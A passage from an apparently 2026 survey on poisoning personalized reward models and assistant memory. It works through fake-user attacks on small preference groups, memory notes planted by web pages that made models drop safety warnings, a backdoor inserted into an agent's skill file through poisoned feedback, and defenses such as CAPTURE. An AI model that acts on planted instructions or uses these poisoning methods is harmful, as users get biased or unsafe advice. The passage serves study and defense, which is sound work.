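Fake users could also take a prototype away from a real minority. Suppose 900 users sit at 0 on some scale of taste, 30 sit at 1, and the system has two prototypes, one at each position. Then 20 fake users arrive at 3. K-means, a standard clustering method, tries to minimize the total squared distance between users and their prototypes. That total is 48 if the fake users share a prototype with the minority, but 29 if they have their own and the minority shares one with the majority. The minority therefore loses its prototype and is assigned to the majority's, now at 0.03, although no fake user imitated the minority's tastes. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses K-means to choose its first prototypes,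 then refines them on users' actual choices, which might repair some of this damage.

### Meta reward modeling

A third design learns a shared starting point and adapts it to each user. Cai and colleagues built theirs, meta reward modeling, for people who supply only a few comparisons. Each user's reward is a weighted mix of shared scoring functions. The experiments used just two functions, so the personal part of the model was two numbers. Training repeats four steps:

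1. Give each user in the batch the shared starting weights $w_0$.
2. Adjust that user's weights with one training step on a tenth of their comparisons, known as the support set: $w_i = w_0-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{support}}(w_0)$.
3. Measure the loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ of the adjusted weights on the other nine tenths.
4. Change $w_0$ and the scoring functions to reduce these losses.

When a new user arrives later, the system adjusts only that user's weights and leaves everything shared as it was.

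Step 4 pays extra attention to users whom the model still predicts badly. It multiplies each loss by

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_i-\tau}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a cutoff that separates the harder half of the batch from the easier half, and $\gamma$ was 0.5. Each batch had two users. If the cutoff lies midway between their losses and one loss is higher by 1, the harder user gets a weight of 0.73 and the easier one 0.27.

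Cai and colleagues call this objective robust, meaning robust to differences between users, not to attackers. A fake user could keep the extra weight throughout training by mixing contradictory votes with the ones that serve the attack. The published loss also sums over a user's comparisons instead of averaging them, so an account with more comparisons would look harder to learn.

The experiments used two datasets collected from real people. PRISM has 1,287 users with about six conversations each, and a set of Reddit summaries has 40 annotators. Half of the people supplied training data, and the other half were treated as new users. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the new users' choices. The results for the Reddit summaries use 100 training comparisons from each annotator.

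| Method | Personal part | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | None | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| VPL | Vector from an encoder | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| PAL | Mixture weights | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | Fitted weights | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta reward modeling | Weights adapted from a shared start | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| The same, with a newer pretrained model | Weights adapted from a shared start | 65.2% | 69.6% |

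Meta reward modeling ranked first on both datasets, but it beat a single model shared by all users by less than two points, and part of that lead came from its newer pretrained base model. VPL's 25-point gain on simulated users disappeared on real ones. When personalization adds so little, new users mostly get the shared preferences, so poisoned data in the shared part would probably have almost its full effect on them.

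On PRISM, the model predicted only 37.9% of choices correctly for the worst-served tenth of new users. Some of this low accuracy is due to chance, since each person's test data came from about three conversations. Without the extra attention to hard users, accuracy was 37.2%, so a developer worried about fake users would lose little by leaving it out. Cai and colleagues measured only the reward model's predictions and did not use it to train an assistant.

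### Twenty fake users in two groups

Some arithmetic shows who would be hurt. Suppose honest users score an answer at −0.2 and an alternative at 0, so the assistant should give the alternative. An attacker runs 20 fake users who all score the first answer at +1. Among 980 honest users, the mean becomes

$$\frac{980\times(-0.2)+20\times 1}{1000}=-0.176$$

and the assistant still gives the alternative. In a group of 30 honest users, the same 20 accounts produce

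$$\frac{30\times(-0.2)+20\times 1}{50}=+0.28$$

and the assistant switches to the attacker's answer. Raising the mean to zero takes 196 fake users in the large population and six in the small group. A platform with 100 million users is no safer in this respect if it learns separately from groups of 30.

The fake users first have to get into the group. In systems that group people by taste, they could copy the group's known preferences on everything except the target of the attack, as shills in recommender systems do with filler ratings. Fake accounts are also plentiful. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) cites Facebook's report that it removed around 6 billion of them in 2019.

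A personalized system also has each member's own comparisons. A common way to combine them with the group's mean is

$$\text{estimate}=\frac{k}{k+n}\times\text{group mean}+\frac{n}{k+n}\times\text{own mean}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons the member has made, and $k$ is the number that the group's mean is worth. With $k=10$, the estimate for an honest member of the poisoned group is +0.28 with no history, +0.04 after 10 comparisons and −0.152 after 90. It reaches zero at 14, so anyone with a shorter history gets the attacker's answer. New members of small groups are the most exposed.

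The published systems are more complicated than this formula, and a user's own data may help less than the formula predicts. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) gave several reward models 50 examples from each of five simulated users. Two of the models, which both combine specialized subnetworks, predicted the users' preferences less accurately after adapting than before.

Developers can dilute the influence of the 20 fake users by giving everyone the same starting model. That model would be further from the tastes of any real minority, so those people would need more comparisons before the system served them well. Kim and colleagues note that federated methods for conflicting preferences usually train one model per group of similar clients, and that nobody had checked whether this gives personalized reward models a better start.

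### What theory adds

Farhadkhani and colleagues studied systems in which each user has a personal model $\theta_i$ and a penalty ties it to a shared model $\rho$. Training minimizes

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i)+\lambda\sum_i\lVert\rho-\theta_i\rVert^2$$

The first term fits each user's own data. The formula in the example is a special case, with squared errors for the fit and $k$ in place of $\lambda$.

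For linear and logistic regression, they proved that an honest user who supplies enough data gets a personal model close to the one that user wants, whatever everyone else does. The logistic regression result covers reward models that are linear in fixed features, because the Bradley-Terry model then becomes a logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features. But how much data is enough depends on what other users submit, so an attacker can raise the amount needed.

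Accounts that make more comparisons also have more influence in this framework, because each account's weight in the shared value is proportional to $n/(k+n)$. If the 30 honest members have made 10 comparisons each and the 20 fake users 1,000 each, every honest member has a weight of 0.5 and every fake user has a weight of 0.99. The group's value then rises from +0.28 to +0.48.

A worse flaw of the squared penalty is that a single user can move the shared model anywhere by reporting an extreme enough personal model, because a personal model pulls harder on the shared one the further away it is. In the group of 30, one account could produce the same +0.28 by reporting a score of 14.68. A rating scale that ends at 1 prevents this, but comparisons have no top score, so someone who always picks the longer answer can make length count for more and more in their personal model.

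Farhadkhani and colleagues demonstrated this on handwritten digits with ten honest users who had 6,000 images each. One attacker wanted the shared model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack succeeded against the squared-distance penalty, and a version that used only false data needed 2,000 images, compared with the honest users' combined 60,000. The attack failed when they replaced the squared distance with the plain distance, which limits every user to the same maximum pull on the shared model, however extreme their own model is.

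### Evidence from classifiers

The best experimental evidence that the effects of poisoning can stay within a group comes from models that classify images and text. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020), the attacker trained a private model on similar data, used it to divide that data into 100 clusters, then picked one cluster and added mislabeled examples from it.

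In one test, they fine-tuned the language model BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 12,500 honest reviews. When a cluster had twice as many poisoned reviews as honest ones, accuracy on the worst-hit cluster fell by 50.6 percentage points. Accuracy on all other reviews fell by less than one point, so a developer who watched only overall accuracy would probably have missed the attack. With half as many poisoned reviews as honest ones, the worst loss was 5.1 points. Image models were easier to attack. In a model that predicts gender from photographs, 29 false labels in a training set of about 7,000 raised the error in one group by 50 points.

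Jagielski and colleagues generally found larger models easier to attack. They suggest that larger models may learn more group-specific rules, which is also the aim of personalization. They proved a related result for an idealized learner that decides separately for each subgroup. An attacker can probably corrupt its decisions about the smallest subgroup with fewer than twice as many data points as that subgroup is expected to contribute, however large the rest of the dataset is.

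*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that nearly all subgroups are similarly vulnerable when no model of the chosen type can separate the classes perfectly. Preference data are like this because people disagree about the same pair of answers. The comparison with classifiers is still loose, because a group's taste in answers has no correct label that honest people would mostly agree on, as a photograph does.

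### Protecting the group from its own dissenters

The group in the example could use the median instead of the mean. With 30 honest users at −0.2 and 20 fake ones at +1, the median stays at −0.2, and it moves only when the fake users match or outnumber the honest ones. The median is one of the simplest robust aggregation rules that federated systems use. In one dimension, the plain-distance penalty of Farhadkhani and colleagues also produces the median.

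If the 20 accounts instead belong to real people who love the answer, the numbers are the same, so the median is still −0.2 and two fifths of the group have no effect on the result. The table shows what happens as members build up a history, with $k=10$ as before.

| Own comparisons | Honest member, group mean | Honest member, group median | Real dissenter, group median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.28 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
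| 10 | +0.04 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 90 | −0.152 | −0.2 | +0.88 |

Personalization reduces the conflict for dissenters who vote, but those who never vote always get the majority's answer. The estimate for dissenters who vote reaches zero after two comparisons, because they feel strongly and the system uses their own voting record.

The median also works this well only because the 30 honest users agree exactly, and an attacker can shift it further when they disagree. If their scores are spread evenly between about −0.7 and +0.3, their mean is still −0.2, but the 20 fake users move the median to +0.13 and the assistant gives the attacker's answer.

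No better rule can remove this problem, as Farhadkhani and colleagues proved. Take the 30 accounts at −0.2 and the 20 at +1, and suppose the system knows that 20 of the 50 are fake. If the fake ones are those at +1, the honest mean is −0.2. But they could instead be 20 of the 30 at −0.2, which leaves 10 real people there and 20 at +1, with a mean of +0.6. A rule that answers −0.2 is right in one case and wrong by 0.8 in the other, which is two thirds of the gap between the real users. In general, with $F$ fake users among $N$, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than

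$$\frac{F}{N-F}$$

times the largest disagreement between honest users. For 20 fake users, that is two thirds in the group of 30 and about 2% in the population of 980. Once half the accounts are fake, no guarantee of this kind is possible at all.

These limits apply to rules that use only the preferences. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that learning systems should train only on data from verified sources, but they add that verified users also have reasons to distort their answers. They also say that discarding outliers may be unethical, because it can mean rejecting a minority's views.

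Some methods reverse dissenting labels instead of just ignoring them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) trains one shared reward function while learning a trust score for each rater. Raters who agree with the current reward gain trust, and those who answer at random lose it. If a rater consistently disagrees, the score turns negative and the system reverses their labels. When there is a right answer, this gets useful information from a saboteur's labels. Applied at full strength to the 20 real dissenters, it would turn their +1 into −1 and the group's mean into −0.52, so their votes for the answer would lower its reward.

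Deleting suspicious data can hurt a minority too. Jagielski and colleagues tried a defense called activation clustering on a poisoned group of photographs. It removed all the poison, but it discarded 25.7% of the training data. The group's loss in accuracy shrank only from 22.2 to 18.8 points, and accuracy on everyone else fell by 3.8 points. The group's remaining loss presumably came from discarding honest photographs, including some of its own.

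### An attack on one person's account

An attacker can target one person without fake users by breaking into their account or getting them to record false preferences. Poddar and colleagues came close to testing this when they randomly reversed some of the answers VPL uses to set up a user's vector. With a quarter of the answers reversed, VPL still beat the models without personalization. With half reversed, the answers contained no information, and VPL did about as well as a model given no information about the user. Longer questionnaires improved predictions even when many answers were reversed.

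An attacker who reverses every answer would do more harm than random noise. In the dataset with one user who cares about helpfulness and one who cares about honesty, the reversed answers make each user look like the other. VPL would then predict the wrong user's choices, and its accuracy should drop from about 75% to about 25%, far below guessing. Poddar and colleagues envisaged asking each user two to eight questions, so the attack would take at most eight false answers.

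A long history of honest comparisons protects a member here too. In the group of 30 with no fake users, ten false comparisons at +1 move a new member's estimate from −0.2 to +0.4. The same ten move the estimate of a member with 90 honest comparisons only to −0.09.

If the false data determine only that person's personal part of the model, the damage stays with them. The same is true of a false note in an assistant's text memory. If the data also train the shared part, the damage affects other people too, though usually very little. For example, when the victim is the member with 90 honest comparisons, the group's mean moves from −0.2 to −0.196.

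Whether this happens can depend on when the person joined. In meta reward modeling, nine tenths of a training user's comparisons update the shared scoring functions and starting weights, while people who join after training affect only their own models. Roughly 640 people took part in training on PRISM, so each supplied about 0.16% of the influence on those shared parts. Only 20 took part in training on the Reddit summaries, so one stolen account would have supplied 5%. An attacker who used that account to corrupt the scoring functions could affect every user's personal model, as BapFL's poisoned encoder did in federated learning.

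*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a system that stores each training user's weights and applies them unchanged. False comparisons added later to a training user's account would have no effect until the developer retrained the model. For a new user, they would take effect without retraining, because the system computes that user's weights on the spot from a small set of comparisons.

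## Preferences planted in an assistant's memory

An attacker can also plant false preferences in an assistant's memory without breaking into the user's account, by putting a sentence on a web page or in a document that the assistant will read. If the assistant saves that sentence as a fact about its user, the sentence can affect conversations weeks later. This attack doesn't depend on the model being retrained, as attacks through votes do.

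### How a sentence becomes a preference

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe memory as three operations. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the stored notes and $U$ be what the user types and attaches in one conversation. The system first writes new notes:

$$\mathcal{M}'=\mathcal{M}\cup W(U,\mathcal{M})$$

In a later conversation, the user sends a new message $U'$. The system retrieves some notes, and the language model $G$ answers with those notes in front of it:

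$$y=G\big(U',\,R(U',\mathcal{M}')\big)$$

$G$ is the same model both times, and only its input has changed. The attack succeeds only if the system writes the false note, retrieves it at the right moment and acts on it.

Products handle these steps differently. In ChatGPT, the model itself determines when to save a note, and all saved notes go into its input. In Mem0, an open-source memory system, a separate program reads each conversation and selects what to keep, then looks up the notes closest in meaning to each new question.

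*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) shows that one planted note can make an assistant omit a safety warning. A user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite normally gave a 333-word answer that began with a warning never to run it indoors or in an attached garage. After a web page planted a note that the user wanted very short answers without warnings, the whole answer was "Under an eave or awning," and the user had no way to tell that a warning was missing.

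Deleting a false note should undo the damage and is far easier than retraining a model, but the user has to find the note and any copies. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked planted instructions through five memory systems for AI agents. When an agent followed a planted instruction, it sometimes recorded what it had done, which copied the instruction into a new note. Of the later tasks in which a system retrieved planted text, 18% to 40% involved at least one such copy.

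### What Microsoft counted

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were trying to plant preferences through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and to either remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to store an entire advertisement in the assistant's memory. Free software for making the buttons is available, and its makers advertise it as a way to get a website cited in AI answers.

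These figures count attempts. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or how many recommendations changed. It says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviors reported earlier no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot. The count also includes only buttons sent by email. It shows that companies have the motive and the tools, but not that anyone received biased advice.

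Microsoft advises people to check where such a link leads before clicking, and to look through their assistant's saved memories for anything they don't remember adding.

### How often planted preferences work

Cahyono's experiment comes closest to measuring what Microsoft didn't. A user asks an assistant for a two-line summary of a news article that contains one visible line addressed to AI assistants. The assistant writes its own notes about the user and later answers questions about 100 everyday decisions. Each question has a few critical items, such as the danger of carbon monoxide, and an item counts as missing from the answer only if two AI judges agree.

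| Model | Saved the planted preference | Answers missing a critical item | The same after a clean article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 93% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 84% | 7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 65% | 34% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13% | No real change | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | No real change | – |

The 65% for GLM-5.3 Flash overstates the attack's success, because the model also noted a preference for brevity in 45% of the clean runs, presumably because the user had asked for a short summary. Twenty of the questions depended on the user's own values, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With the planted note in memory, DeepSeek simply picked an option in 95% of its answers to these questions, and Gemini did so in 80%. With neutral memory, no model did so in more than 3%.

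Sincere preferences cause some of the same harm. When the user really had asked for short, simple answers, the share of Gemini's answers with a missing item rose from 16% to 64%, and Claude Haiku's rose from 4% to 14%. A planted note can therefore look ordinary, and a filter that searches memory for malicious content would miss it. Cahyono tried having the model list the essential points before it received the user's profile. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing content than an instruction never to leave out important information.

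Whether an assistant saves a planted preference depends heavily on how the text is worded. Pulipaka and colleagues tried to plant 500 false preferences and beliefs through documents. When they put each false claim in an invented user review, GPT-5.5 saved it 4.2% of the time. They then had one language model rewrite the text repeatedly while another criticized the failures, and the success rate rose to 99.8%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 0% to 64.2%, but it was only 6.5% for claims about actions an agent should take.

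Saved notes mostly affected answers to related questions. When a later question was close to the note's subject, a memory manager retrieved the note 90% to 95% of the time, and the models then followed it in 42% to 85% of conversations. For unrelated questions, the memory manager retrieved the note 3% to 8% of the time. This suits an advertiser, because a planted brand preference would rarely surface until the user asked about something to buy.

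Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public chat services. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note 24 times, and Kimi saved it 22 times. But they chose these attacks from ones that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results show that the attack works on real products but don't measure how often a new attempt would succeed.

Other tests found larger gaps between saving a note and following it. In *MemoryDojo*, four of the five memory systems stored simple planted instructions at least 97% of the time. When a system retrieved one, the agent carried it out in only about a quarter of tasks, and in 14% with Mem0. Optimized wording raised that rate to as much as 64%. Planted instructions affected fewer later tasks, between 0% and 5.3%, when the memory already held about 50 innocent conversations than in the same tests without that history. New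 users may therefore be the most exposed, as they were in small preference groups.

Coding agents keep some of their memory in text files that they read at the start of a session. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside content rarely got Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to overwrite these files, though this finding comes from early trials rather than a full experiment. Rules already in the files could affect the current session and later ones. People often copy such files from public collections, so an attacker may not need to trick the agent into overwriting them.

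One defense is to tell the assistant not to save preferences it finds in documents. Pulipaka and colleagues optimized such an instruction, which cut the attack's success rate on Kimi-K2.6 from 95.0% to 6.2%. When the attacker adapted to the instruction, the rate rose back to 64.6%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same defense completely stopped both the original and adapted attacks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that existing defenses against instructions hidden in outside content only partly protect against attacks on memory.

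### A changed mind or a planted one

A rule against saving anything from documents can also make an assistant miss real changes in its user's preferences, because the evidence of a change may be in a document. Suppose an assistant has noted that its user likes detailed technical explanations. Six weeks later, it reads in a document that the user wants short summaries without code. The user may have become a manager, may want brevity only in morning meetings, or may have been sarcastic about a long answer. An attacker may also have written the sentence.

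*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) proves a limit on how well any rule that uses only recency and provenance can tell these cases apart. Recency is how long ago the assistant last saw support for the preference that a new claim contradicts. Provenance is the channel the claim came through: the user's own messages, tool outputs, retrieved documents or shared files.

Call a combination of recency and channel $v$. Let $g(v)$ be the share of genuine changes that look like $v$, $a(v)$ the share of planted claims that do, and $d(v)$ the probability that the rule accepts a claim that looks like $v$. The rule makes two kinds of error:

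$$\text{false acceptance}=\sum_v a(v)\,d(v),\qquad \text{false rejection}=1-\sum_v g(v)\,d(v)$$

Adding them gives

$$1-\sum_v \big(g(v)-a(v)\big)\,d(v)$$

The best a rule can do is accept whenever $g(v)$ is larger than $a(v)$ and reject otherwise. The sum is then the total variation distance between genuine and planted claims, which is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never look alike. An attacker will try to make it small. If $\delta$ is the smallest distance any attacker can achieve, then against the worst attacker

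$$\text{false acceptance}+\text{false rejection}\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

With $\delta=0.3$, the two error rates of any rule based only on recency and source add up to at least 0.7. Suppose recency gives no information and 60% of genuine changes arrive in the user's own messages and 40% in documents, while for planted claims the split is 30% and 70%. The distance is then 0.3. A rule that accepts only what arrives in the user's messages reaches the minimum of 0.7, because it accepts 30% of planted claims and rejects 40% of genuine changes. Accepting everything or rejecting everything gives 1.

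Hossain and colleagues measured a distance of 0.335 for one particular attacker, using 480 planted claims matched with genuine changes on the same topic and at the same point in an episode. The two error rates therefore had to sum to at least 0.665. A filter that trusted only the user's channel accepted 20.8% of the planted claims and rejected 45.6% of the genuine changes, which is almost exactly that minimum. Adding recency to the filter would not have helped in this sample, probably in part because the matching removed much of the difference in timing.

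The limit doesn't apply to a system that uses more evidence than recency and channel. Hossain and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the entire interaction history, and it averaged 83.5% accuracy over the two kinds of claim. Its error rates on the two kinds add up to 0.33, about half the limit. But they trained and tested the classifier against the same type of attack, so an attacker who knew about it could probably do better.

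### The gate, the quarantine and the question

CAPTURE is a memory system that tries to use this extra evidence. A small language model reads each event and extracts any claim about the user's preferences, along with its scope and whether it sounds permanent. A learned gate then compares the claim with a running summary of the user's history, which the system updates according to how much time has passed. The gate gives a probability to each of six actions:

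- keep the existing preference
- add a new one
- narrow the existing one to a particular setting
- replace it
- quarantine the claim
- ask the user

Narrowing a note matters because many apparent contradictions are exceptions. A user who wants short answers in meetings may still want long ones in design reviews, and a system that can only replace notes would lose one of these preferences.

CAPTURE's memory has three layers that fade at different speeds. After two weeks without new support, a stable preference keeps 87% of its strength, a preference tied to one setting keeps 25%, and a passing goal keeps less than 0.1%. These figures ignore an extra learned factor. CAPTURE overwrites a stable preference only after high-confidence evidence arrives from the user's channel in two separate sessions or three times in one session.

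A quarantined claim stays in storage, but the assistant can't retrieve it, so it can't affect any answer. If further evidence supports the claim within 14 days, CAPTURE moves it into the usable memory. Otherwise, CAPTURE deletes it from the active store. Of the attacks that CAPTURE blocked, 58% ended this way. Quarantine also delays real changes, and a user who mentions a change only once may have to repeat it.

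CAPTURE asks a question when the gate is too uncertain, meaning that the entropy of its action probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, exceeds 1.24, where $p_i$ is the probability of action $i$. For example, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% give an entropy of 1.03, so the system acts without asking, while 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 1.28, so it asks. Hossain and colleagues chose the threshold to allow at most one question in every 12 interactions.

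Asking the user can reduce errors below the limit because the answer is new evidence. If genuine and planted claims are equally common and $\delta=0.3$, the best rule that never asks is wrong 35% of the time. Always asking does better if the probability of a wrong answer plus the harm from the interruption, measured as a fraction of the harm from one mistake, is below 0.35. In the simulations, answers were wrong 8% of the time, so asking would do better if the interruption did less than 0.27 times the harm of a mistake.

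This argument assumes that the attacker can't influence the user's answer, which isn't true of a user who clicks yes to every question. But asking the user could be very effective against the buttons Microsoft found, since few people who wanted a summary would confirm that they also wanted their assistant to trust the company behind the button from then on.

### Testing CAPTURE

Hossain and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,400 simulated episodes, each with 12 to 20 events, and tested CAPTURE on 480 of them. An attack counts as successful if the planted claim gets into usable memory and an answer then follows it. A genuine update counts as accepted if later answers follow it.

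| Method | Poisoning success | Genuine updates accepted | Success of outside attackers | Success of an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor the newest evidence | 51.6% | 85.7% | 50.4% | Not tested |
| Provenance filter | 20.0% | 74.1% | 26.3% | 22.1% |
| Standard network with the same training labels | 15.9% | 82.1% | 22.5% | 27.9% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 18.3% | 24.7% |

CAPTURE beat the provenance filter on both security and openness to change. Much of the improvement came from training on labeled examples of planted and genuine claims, since an ordinary neural network trained on the same labels achieved most of it. But removing channel information from CAPTURE raised poisoning success by 14 points. Removing the questions raised it by 5 points and lowered the share of genuine updates accepted by 3.6 points.

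The adaptive attacker had a copy of CAPTURE's published weights. For each planted claim, it generated 32 paraphrases and chose the one that the copied gate seemed most likely to store. This more than doubled the attack's success rate, from 11.5% to 24.7%. The rate for the filter was slightly lower, at 22.1%, but the difference is within the margin of error. CAPTURE still accepted more genuine updates than the filter.

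This comparison favors the filter more than it appears to. The filter checks only the channel, not the wording of a claim, so paraphrasing was unlikely to defeat it. An attacker who knew about the filter would change the channel instead, but the adaptive test kept the channel fixed.

### Text that the user pastes

The most useful channel for such an attacker is the user. In a third of the simulated attacks, the attacker put a claim in an outside document, and the user later pasted the passage containing it into the conversation. The system labeled the passage as coming from the user, although the attacker had written it.

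| How the planted claim arrived | Provenance filter | CAPTURE |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in outside content | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Poisoned summaries | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Text pasted by the user | 43.6% | 17.5% |

CAPTURE is safer than the filter only against pasted text, the last row. Over the first two kinds of attack, the filter averages 8.2% and CAPTURE averages 8.5%. The gap between their overall averages, 11.5% for CAPTURE and 20.0% for the filter, therefore depends on the decision to make pasted text a third of all attacks, and nobody knows the real share. If people rarely paste hostile text, the simple filter is about as safe, though it would still reject more genuine changes.

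Pasted text was also a weak point for CAPTURE, accounting for about half of the successful attacks on it. The adaptive attacker succeeded with pasted text 38.1% of the time. In another 21% of the successful attacks, the attacker repeated a small shift over many turns until it looked like a gradual change of taste. Hossain and colleagues say they haven't solved that problem.

The buttons that Microsoft found raise a similar difficulty, because text written by the company behind the button arrives in the user's own message box. A more detailed provenance record might help. An app can often tell whether the user typed a passage, pasted it or followed a link that filled it in, but CAPTURE's four channels don't separate these cases. Labeling them separately would make planted claims easier to distinguish, which means a larger $\delta$ in the bound. Some cases would remain ambiguous, because people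 also paste text they agree with.

### Simulated users

Language models wrote the text of all 2,400 episodes, and CAPTURE learned from examples generated by the same program. To reduce the risk that the gate had only learned patterns specific to that program, Hossain and colleagues used a different model family to write the test episodes and recruited 12 outside testers to write 240 attacks. CAPTURE did worse against the testers' attacks, at 18.3%, than against the generated ones, but it still beat the filter. In a separate check, human annotators agreed with the program's labels 83.6% of the time, so the gate learned from a fair number of questionable examples.

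Hossain and colleagues also collected conversations from 40 real people over two to three weeks, then inserted attacks they had written themselves. Poisoning succeeded 12% of the time with CAPTURE and 15% with the filter, a difference too small to rely on with 240 attacks. Whenever CAPTURE asked a question, the replay gave the participant's recorded verdict as a perfect answer, and no real user has yet had to answer one of CAPTURE's questions about an attack.

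### Feedback that rewrites a skill file

Some agents also have a skill file, a page of written instructions that the agent reads before every task. Unlike one user's notes, the file may serve many people. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) showed that poisoned feedback can put a backdoor into such a file.

They attacked SkillOpt, a program that improves a skill file automatically:

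1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, and SkillOpt scores the results against reference answers.
2. A language model called the Analyst studies the failures and proposes edits to the file.
3. SkillOpt merges the edits, ranks them and keeps a few.
4. It tests the edited file on separate validation tasks and adopts it only if the score improves.

The attacker can contribute tasks and reference answers but can't change the file, the model or SkillOpt. In the main test, 30% of 400 trivia questions contained a trigger, and the attacker had set their reference answers to a fixed phrase. SkillOpt therefore marked correct answers to these questions wrong. The Analyst looked for a pattern in these failures and wrote a rule that the agent should give the attacker's phrase whenever the trigger appeared.

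This happened in all three runs. Each final file made the agent give the phrase on 200 of 200 new questions with the trigger and on none of 200 without it. In the one run with a matched clean comparison, the poisoned file scored 169 out of 200 on ordinary questions and the clean file 171. Because the rule was in plain English, a developer could have found it by reading the file, which isn't possible with a backdoor in a model's weights. Deleting the rule ended the behavior without lowering accuracy. In two runs, the rule was in a section that SkillOpt's routine edits aren't allowed to change, so those edits wouldn't have removed it.

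The same attack failed on spreadsheet tasks, where the agent had to write a particular phrase into a particular cell. No file kept the exact rule, and the agent never produced the phrase in 120 tests. SkillOpt instructs the Analyst to write general advice and avoid specific values, which removed the details the attack depended on. When Koh and colleagues relaxed that instruction, the Analyst wrote the exact rule in all three runs. SkillOpt dropped the rule at the ranking step in two of them but kept it in the third, where the agent followed it in 32 of 40 tests. The instruction to generalize wasn't designed as a defense, and it can also remove useful specific rules.

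The validation step gave less protection than it seems to, because SkillOpt accepts or rejects all of a file's edits together. In one test, adding only the backdoor left the validation score at 17.0%, and the file passed 3 of 10 trials. Adding an unrelated useful edit raised the score to 37.8%, and the file passed all 10. The useful edit alone scored 37.3%, so the backdoor was accepted despite having no noticeable effect on the score. Koh and colleagues suggest testing the file with each edit left out in turn and recording which feedback led to each edit, but they haven't tried either.

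If the Analyst learned from users' ratings instead of reference answers, a planted rule such as "this company's customers prefer answers that recommend its own products" might look reasonable even to someone who read the file. Koh and colleagues didn't test ratings, and they used only one optimizer and one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In their main attack, the phrase resembled the trigger, which seems to have helped the Analyst keep it. An unrelated phrase worked in one run, where they also poisoned a tenth of the validation answers.

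## Real users who exaggerate their preferences

People who distort a system's estimate of what users want are often ordinary users. Someone who thinks a restaurant deserves three stars may give it one because its average looks too high. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same habit in online rating systems, where users post extreme scores to pull the overall rating toward their own view. These raters are real people with one account each, and they want the system to work well for them.

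### The mean and the median

Suppose three people rate how much technical detail an assistant should give. Their honest answers are 0, 0.4 and 1, and the assistant uses the mean, 0.47. The third person wants more detail and reports 2 instead of 1, which raises the mean to 0.8. The first person can then report −2.4 to lower the mean to 0, so when one rater exaggerates, the others have a reason to do the same.

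Capping the scale at 1 doesn't solve this. The third person can no longer exaggerate, but the second can report 0.2 instead of 0.4, which makes the mean exactly the 0.4 they want.

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof when each rater prefers results closer to their own ideal. The median of the three honest answers is 0.4, and it stays there if the third rater reports 2. That rater can move it only by reporting less than 0.4, which makes the result worse for them.

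### How one labeler can steer RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to preference training. In its setting, $k$ labelers each judge $n$ fixed pairs of answers, and labeler $i$'s reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The developer knows the features, but only labeler $i$ knows the weights. An honest labeler chooses between answers with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on their true weights, and a strategic one chooses as if they had different weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward, while each labeler cares only about their own reward from the finished assistant.

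One of their examples has two labelers and two possible answers. In the version below, the first labeler cares only about detail and the second only about caution. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on caution.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2, true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Honest total | 1 | 0.75 |
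| Labeler 1, pretending to dislike caution | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The lie changes the winner from A to B. Labeler 1 gains 0.25, and labeler 2 loses everything. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to protect the worst-off labeler.

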